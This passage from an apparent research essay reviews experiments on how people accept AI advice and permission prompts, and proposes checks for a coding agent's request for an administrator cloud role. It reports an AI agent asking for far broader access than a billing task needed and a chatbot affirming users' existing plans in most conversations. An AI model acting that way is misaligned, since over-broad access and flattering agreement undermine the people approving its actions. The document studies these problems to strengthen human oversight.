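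This fits the Waterloo and Guelph result, in which a chatbot's plausible but bad reasons persuaded people who did not know a fact that contradicted them. For an access change, a short statement of consequences, such as "this role can delete every database in the account", might help more than a long argument for the role, because a person can compare it with the task without knowing how cloud roles work. None of these experiments tested this.

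### Links that people don't open

All the AI answers in Kim's experiment came with links to sources. Participants clicked at least one link on about a third of the questions, but they reported basing their answer on their own reading of the linked sources about twice as often as they clicked. Some had apparently read only the titles. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

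Expressed doubt did not measurably increase clicking on links either. In the first-person group, it led people to run their own searches instead. This makes sense if they suspected that links accompanying an uncertain answer would be unreliable too, but it is a problem for Lit and colleagues' proposal that a company chatbot should link to internal security policies. An employee who distrusts the chatbot might ignore the linked policy along with the advice and search the public web, which does not contain the employer's rules.

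Extra effort also discourages people from consulting a second source. In one part of Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, students had to type a code within a time limit to see a personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and 24.6% with a ten-character code. Many students tried to enter the longer codes but ran out of time. The codes also got longer as the game went on, so boredom may have contributed to the drop. A link is easier to use than a ten-character code, but opening a policy document and finding the right sentence takes longer than ten seconds.

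These experiments don't show how sources affect whether people accept advice, because none of them compared the same answer with and without links. A link could make bad advice look better researched to people who never open it.

### Advice from an AI or a person

Experiments give little reason to think that a label such as "written by AI" would deter people from following advice. At Meta, too, the employee who exposed company data apparently knew that a bot had written the advice.

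Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave people the chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. The experimenters promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Before deciding, participants chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. After exclusions, the sample was 572 people, including those who gave the advice. The researchers truthfully told participants which kind of adviser they had.

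People rated the AI as more trustworthy and its advice as more convincing, both by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large difference. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The results don't rule out an effect, as they are compatible with anything from AI advice reducing donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1.

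The better-rated adviser did not change behaviour more partly because the AI and human advisers gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90. The AI also affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Advice that agrees with a person's first answer gives them no reason to change it, so the experiment provides little evidence about what people do when an AI they trust recommends something they had not planned.

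The AI's tendency to agree is a risk for access changes. An engineer who asks "can I just give it the administrator role?" has already suggested an answer, and the chatbot may endorse it. Testing the chatbot beforehand might not reveal this. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to the same model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, far more than it suggested to people in conversation. A company that tests its chatbot with single questions could likewise see it recommend narrow permissions every time, without learning what it tells an engineer who already favours broad ones.

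Jones and colleagues found a difference in people's behaviour as well as in their ratings. In their fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A good record also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. But the researchers did not label the advisers as AI or human, so the gap in persuasion probably reflects how well the advisers argued.

In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the advice carried different source labels, but students gave similar weight to enterprise AI, personal AI and a human expert. When students saw both AI recommendations, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast. Earlier experiments summarised by Maier and colleagues had mixed results. Advice to be dishonest worked equally well from an AI and from a person, but in a set of economic games people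 preferred human advice and were more generous after receiving it.

To isolate the effect of a source label, researchers would have to show people identical advice and randomly assign the label. Maier changed the adviser along with the label, Jones changed only the adviser, and Liu and Sinchaisri tied each label to particular forecasting tasks. Still, the existing evidence suggests that a company should not rely on an "AI-generated" label to make employees check an access change.

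### Confidence that the fix will work

All of these experiments used questions with one right answer, or a choice that was up to the participant. Access advice can work and still grant more access than the task needs. In the billing case at Anthropic, the administrator role would almost certainly have let someone read the invoices, so a tool that estimated whether its suggestion would work could truthfully have displayed 99%. For a narrow read-only role, it might have displayed only 85%, because that role could lack a permission the billing page needs.

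A well-calibrated confidence score for whether advice will fix an error would steer people towards the broader grant. The score would not be lower when the advice violated least privilege, and might be higher. Definite wording would have the same effect, because a tool can justifiably write "this will fix the error" about a role that permits everything. A designer would need a separate estimate of whether a narrower permission would be enough.

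An engineer would not learn from experience how far to trust the 99% figure either. Zhang's participants practised on 20 cases and saw the correct answer after every prediction, so they could learn how reliable "9 times out of 10" was. The engineer would see only that the error had gone, as the AI had predicted with 99% confidence.

Researchers could directly test how a confidence display affects acceptance by showing three groups of engineers the same over-broad suggestion. The first group would also see the chance that the suggestion will work, the second would see the chance that a narrower role would also work, and the third would see neither. If the first group accepted the suggestion most often, the confidence display would have made access less secure even though its numbers were accurate.

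## Obstacles that make people check before accepting

A button that stays grey until the user types something can't be overlooked the way a confidence figure can. Designers call such obstacles friction, meaning an extra step, delay or question that a person has to get past before accepting. Security researchers have tested friction on browser warnings and permission dialogs for well over a decade, and other experiments have tested it on AI advice. The security experiments are closer to a real access change because many participants believed their own computers were at risk.

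### Browser warnings in everyday use

When a page may be dangerous, a browser shows a warning, and the user can leave or click through. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million such warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing. The users had agreed to share data about their browsers.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
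|---|---|---|
| Malware (site spreads harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (fake site steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings come from a list of sites that is almost never wrong, so clicking through one almost always means ignoring a real danger. People clicked through between 7% and 23% of these warnings, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. One reason for the difference is that a malware warning fills the page and labels the site as dangerous, whereas a permission prompt looks the same for harmless and harmful commands.

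Another reason may be that the browser users had something to lose. In earlier laboratory studies of similar Firefox certificate warnings, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through, and in one study over 40% said the laboratory setting had influenced them. The test setting may have influenced Anthropic's testers too.

The certificate figures are harder to interpret. A warning may mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set something up badly, so 70.2% is more like an approval rate. Part of the gap between the browsers also comes from how repeat visits were counted. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned again at every visit. Someone who avoids one suspicious site and visits another nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. "Don't ask again" rules distort the approval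 rates for coding agents in the same way.

Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people clicked through Chrome's more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and about 85% of those who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. Akhawe and Felt did not vary the number of clicks at random, so an extra click may have some effect that these figures don't show. Still, there is little reason to expect an "Are you sure?" prompt after an approval to make an engineer reconsider a role.

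People almost never looked for details either. They opened Chrome's explanation of the certificate problem 1.6% of the time, and nobody in the Firefox data opened the technical details. But they seemed to respond to details in the main text. Chrome's warning named the problem there, and click-through ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an unknown issuer. Firefox named the problem only in its last dialog, where the type of problem made little difference. A prompt that puts a cloud role's name behind a "show more" link probably hides it from nearly everyone.

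Technical skill did not reliably protect users. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux has no special protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so the data don't show that experts are generally more reckless.

### Making the safe choice easier

Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning in 2014, using visual cues to steer people towards leaving the page. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of people who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. The designers had mainly hoped to make the warning easier to understand, but the new design did not improve people's understanding of the danger.

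This kind of design suits a browser because leaving the site is nearly always acceptable. Refusing an access request often isn't, because the engineer's program needs to read something. A prompt that steered everyone towards "deny" would block a lot of useful work, and engineers would look for ways around it. It would be better to make the prominent button grant a narrower role. Unlike a browser, the system would then have to work out which narrower role would be enough.

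### Typing the fact that matters

Other designers have tried to make people read one particular line. For *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues hired online workers to review three games on different websites. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which displayed an imitation of a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft software. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two letters, for others.

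The researchers compared an ordinary dialog with several that drew attention to the publisher's name. One version required people to retype the name before they could install anything, and blocked copying and pasting.

| Dialog | Installed from fake publisher | Installed from real publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
| Name in yellow on black | 37 of 94 (39%) | 71 of 110 (65%) |
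| Retype the name | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the fake software about as often as the real software. Requiring them to type the name roughly halved the fake installations and barely affected the real ones, so it helped people distinguish between the two rather than just discouraging them from installing anything. It was also the slowest of the designs.

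Typing the name did not stop everyone who noticed the problem. Of the 31 people who typed the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 could pick the name out of a list afterwards. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus program would protect them. An engineer might similarly type "administrator", notice that it grants too much access, and assume that another control will prevent harm.

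The researchers' second experiment is the closest of these tests to an access change because it used a permission request. A game asked for permission either to store a website cookie, which is routine, or to access all files and folders on the computer.

| Dialog | Granted access to all files | Granted the cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 of 81 (51%) | 47 of 82 (57%) |
| Animation and 10-second wait | 7 of 37 (19%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
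| Retype the permission | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

The wait cut dangerous grants by about 32 percentage points and harmless ones by about 34, so it mostly made people give up. Typing did better, but it also prevented many harmless grants, which it had not done in the first experiment. The groups were small, and typing was the only design with a statistically significant advantage over the ordinary dialog. That advantage appeared on only one measure, the number of people who granted the permission and could not identify it afterwards.

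Slowing people down therefore doesn't necessarily make them check. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, a 2026 study of fraud warnings in mobile payments, treats longer reaction times as a sign that people had begun to deliberate. Some probably had, but Bravo-Lillo's participants waited ten seconds without getting better at telling the requests apart.

### What is left after twenty repetitions

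A dialog that works the first time may fail once people have seen it every day for a month. To test this, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people repeatedly dismiss the same dialog by clicking "yes". One line of text, which people had no need to read, showed how many dialogs they had dismissed. After two and a half minutes, that line changed to an instruction to click "no" and finish early.

Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog followed the new instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow highlighting had helped in the software experiment but made little difference here, where 15% of people who saw it followed the instruction. Among people who had to type the line each time, 74% followed it, as did 58% of those who had to move the mouse across the text from left to right. Everyone had seen many dialogs by then, so the experiment could not measure how far attention had fallen.

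In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how many times people saw a dialog before its text changed. With the ordinary dialog, the share who responded to the change fell by a factor of three as repetition increased. The share did not fall with the two designs that forced people to interact with the text.

The replication was less encouraging. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran the ordinary and mouse-movement versions with the original software. The share of people who noticed the change was:

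| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary, original | Mouse movement, original | Ordinary, replication | Mouse movement, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the replication, moving the mouse over the text still more than doubled the share of people who noticed after 20 dialogs. That share had fallen by 18 percentage points since the first dialog, so the design slowed habituation but did not prevent it. Busse and colleagues did not retest typing.

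People quickly get faster at the mouse movement. In the replication, they took a median of 32 seconds when the design was new to them and under 5 seconds by the twentieth dialog, compared with 2 seconds for an ordinary dialog. Typing stays slow however often people do it. That may be part of why it works, because nobody can learn to do it without looking at the text.

All of these repetitions took place within a few minutes, and people were trying to dismiss dialogs as fast as they could. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) studied friction over a week of ordinary life, trying to help 104 people stop scrolling through short videos. A pop-up worked at first but quickly lost its effect. The participants were resisting their own habits rather than judging advice, but the result is a reason not to trust any dialog that has only been tested for an afternoon.

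### Routine messages that dull the rare warning

People can also become used to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 online workers sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". A browser warning replaced the score either after the first picture or after 14 score boxes.

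One of the warnings looked much like the score box and asked for permission to use the person's location. About 25% of people accepted it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after 14 score boxes. Acceptance of a similar-looking request to install a browser add-on rose from about 25% to 39%, though this evidence is weaker. Acceptance showed no such rise for two dialogs that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

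Tiredness does not seem to explain the result, because people who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning took about as long to dismiss it late in the task as early on. The role of appearance is less certain, because the four warnings differed in what they asked for as well as how they looked. Very few people accepted the offer to save a program, which also left little room for that number to fall. A better test would show the same request in two different designs.

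If Vance and colleagues are right about appearance, permission prompts are usually poorly designed for access changes. A coding agent asks to list the files in a folder and to attach an administrator role in the same box, with the same buttons in the same place. An engineer who spends the morning approving harmless file listings gets used to approving without checking, which is the wrong response to a request for the role. A distinct look for access changes would add no delay and reject no good requests, provided designers used it only for those changes.

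Changing the appearance of warnings from one to the next also helps. The same research group ran a three-week field study, described by BYU News, in which people installed and evaluated three phone apps a day. Each app came with a warning listing the permissions it requested. People heeded these warnings much less as the weeks went on, but the decline was slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Three weeks of use gives better evidence about lasting effects than a few minutes of clicking through warnings. An organisation might still hesitate to vary its warnings, since employees who expect them to look different every time could find it harder to spot a fake one.

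### Number matching in login approvals

Many companies ask employees to confirm a login on their phones. In the simplest version, entering a password on a computer sends the phone a message with "approve" and "deny" buttons. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger this message over and over until the employee taps "approve" by mistake or to make the messages stop.

With number matching, the login screen shows a short number that the employee has to type into their phone to approve the login. If an attacker started the login, the number is on the attacker's screen and the employee can't see it, so approving by reflex is almost impossible, even for someone tired or careless. The attacker can still phone the employee, pretend to be from the IT department and read the number out.

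This is a stronger obstacle than a dialog that people have to retype, because it does not depend on their understanding anything. The protection comes from how the system works and should not fade with repetition. It adds a few seconds to each login and rarely causes a legitimate one to fail.

Typing a displayed number would be a much weaker check on an AI agent's access request. The engineer started the session, so the number would appear on their own screen whether the agent had asked for a read-only role or full control of the account. Typing it would prove that a person was present, which may be useful if an agent could otherwise approve its own requests, but not that the person had read the name of the role. For typing to make people check the request, a designer has to choose text that differs between a good request and a bad one.

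### Thinking before seeing the AI's advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) recruited 199 online workers to test obstacles to accepting AI advice. Each question showed the workers a photograph of a meal. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and explained why, but it picked the wrong one a quarter of the time.

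In the plain versions, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, in one case with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other versions used what psychologists call cognitive forcing, an obstacle meant to make people reason before they settle on an answer:

- People answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
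- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the plain versions and 48% with the forcing versions. The obstacles helped people pick the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8% for the plain versions, but people with no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time.

Answering first, waiting and asking did not differ significantly in their effects, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. Adding a confidence figure to the explanation did not work noticeably better than the explanation alone. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce how often people copied the AI's wrong answer.

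The designs' popularity matters because users can switch to a rival product. Buçinca and colleagues stress that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, people found the forcing versions more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the small differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could have been chance. The evidence for their point is mainly a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from forcing on the full task, though the gain in choosing the ingredient was about the same for everyone.

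### Good advice that people lose

Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with the plain versions. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that they got roughly 67% of those questions correct with forcing and 72% without it, which gives a rough estimate of how much good advice people didn't use because of the obstacles.

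Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often the advice is bad. In the experiment, one suggestion in four was wrong, and the gain and loss nearly cancelled out. If an AI tool instead made 1,000 suggestions about access and 10 were bad, then at the same rates, forcing would reduce the number of bad suggestions that people follow from 6.4 to 4.8, but about 50 good ones would no longer lead to the right result. Forcing would be worthwhile only if the company considered a bad grant at least about 30 times as harmful as a lost good suggestion. A bad grant could plausibly be that harmful if it gave someone an administrator role on a live system, but probably not if it only gave permission to read a test folder.

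Deciding first may also make people more likely to reject good advice. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets all answered first, and they resisted most of the AI's correct advice when it disagreed with them. No group saw the advice first, so it is unclear how much of this resistance came from having committed to an answer. When people have to ask for advice, some never get it, as in the forecasting game by Liu and Sinchaisri. An engineer who didn't ask would miss the tool's suggestion of a narrower role.

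A more serious gap is that this evidence doesn't show whether the obstacles keep working with repeated use. Buçinca's participants answered only about a dozen questions with each design. An engineer required to write an answer before every suggestion could soon learn to type anything, or ask another chatbot what to put. A 30-second wait is even easier to get around, since the engineer can read email until it ends.

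### Having to answer for the decision

Accountability can make people check more without adding a step to the prompt. In an experiment Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people using an automated aid showed less automation bias when told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What people have to answer for therefore matters. An engineer who answers only for how quickly tickets close has a reason to choose the broad role.

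Busse and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Brustoloni and a colleague adapted an email program's warnings to the situation and also tried telling users that others could read their answers. The changes resisted habituation in the laboratory, but adapting the warnings may have helped as much as telling users that others could read their answers. Someone also has to read those answers, which Busse and colleagues consider too much work in many settings.

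Busse's main experiment used money instead of an audience. People reviewed a series of messages and earned a few cents for each properly signed one they opened, but lost everything they had earned so far if they opened one with an unknown signature. The money reduced the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. Seeing 20 routine dialogs first raised that rate by 16 points without the mouse movement, but hardly at all with it. People who had lost more money the first time were slightly more careful afterwards.

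For real access changes, a company could give people quicker feedback by reviewing a sample of approvals each week and telling them which ones were too broad. It would also have to judge refusals, or employees would learn that refusing is always safest for them.

### One request for an administrator role

Suppose a coding agent is building a program that reads a company's invoices. It asks an engineer to give the program the administrator role on the company's cloud account, as Claude chose to do in the billing case at Anthropic. A designer could put five steps in the engineer's way:

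| Step | What it asks of people | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name a narrower role | Choose between two roles | Tested with administrators, but without AI advice |
| State who gains access | Read the key fact and type it | Typing tested on a request for all files; stating who gains access only proposed |
| Ask for a reason | Write a sentence | Proposed; accountability tested on other tasks |
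| Set an expiry date | Pick a date | Proposed |
| Require a second person | Wait for a colleague | Used at Amazon; a second checker tested only on other tasks |

These steps are practical only if they are rare. If an engineer gets 200 requests a week and two are for administrator roles, spending two minutes checking each of those two takes four minutes. Doing the same for every request would take more than six and a half hours, and the engineer would be used to the checks by the end of the week.

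**Offering a narrower role** has the best evidence. In the *Multiview* experiment, people made almost no insecure fixes once a tool had listed the alternatives. The prompt could offer "invoice viewer" as its main button and put the administrator role behind a second choice, as Chrome's redesign did with the dangerous page. An engineer who then clicks the main button out of habit grants too little access, gets an error and asks again, so habituation would do much less damage than it does now. The weakness is that an agent that has just chosen the administrator role may fail to find a narrower one, so a separate tool should look it up.

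**The number of people who gain access** is easy to underestimate. Anyone who can edit the invoice program can use its role, so the prompt might show that 14 people will be able to delete every database in the account. The prompt could then require the engineer to type "delete every database" to continue. Typing the company's name or the word "confirm" would waste time, because an engineer would type the same thing for a harmless request. In Bravo-Lillo's experiments, people typed the text that revealed the danger.

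The engineer should write **the reason** for the request, rather than the agent, which can produce a fluent justification for any role. Writing "It needs to read invoices" takes a few seconds and makes it obvious that the administrator role gives the agent more access than it needs. After the tenth request, though, the engineer may just paste "needed for billing", so the reason is more useful if somebody is going to read it.

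**An expiry date** limits the harm from a wrong grant that nobody checked, though it doesn't make anyone check. If a company reviews its access every 90 days, a wrong grant made at a random time lasts 45 days on average before the next review. A grant that expires after eight hours is open for less than a hundredth of that time. But a program that runs every night will stop working unless someone keeps renewing its role, and people would soon dismiss daily renewal prompts out of habit. Expiry therefore suits a one-off repair better than the invoice program, which needs a narrow, permanent role.

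**The second person** adds the longest delay, since the engineer may have to wait hours for a reply. Amazon's reset required a second person for every coding change on its most important systems. In visual search, adding a second searcher has had mixed results. A colleague who sees both the agent's request and the engineer's approval has good reason to agree with them. The company could instead show the colleague only the task, ask which role a program needs to read invoices, and reveal the request after they answer.
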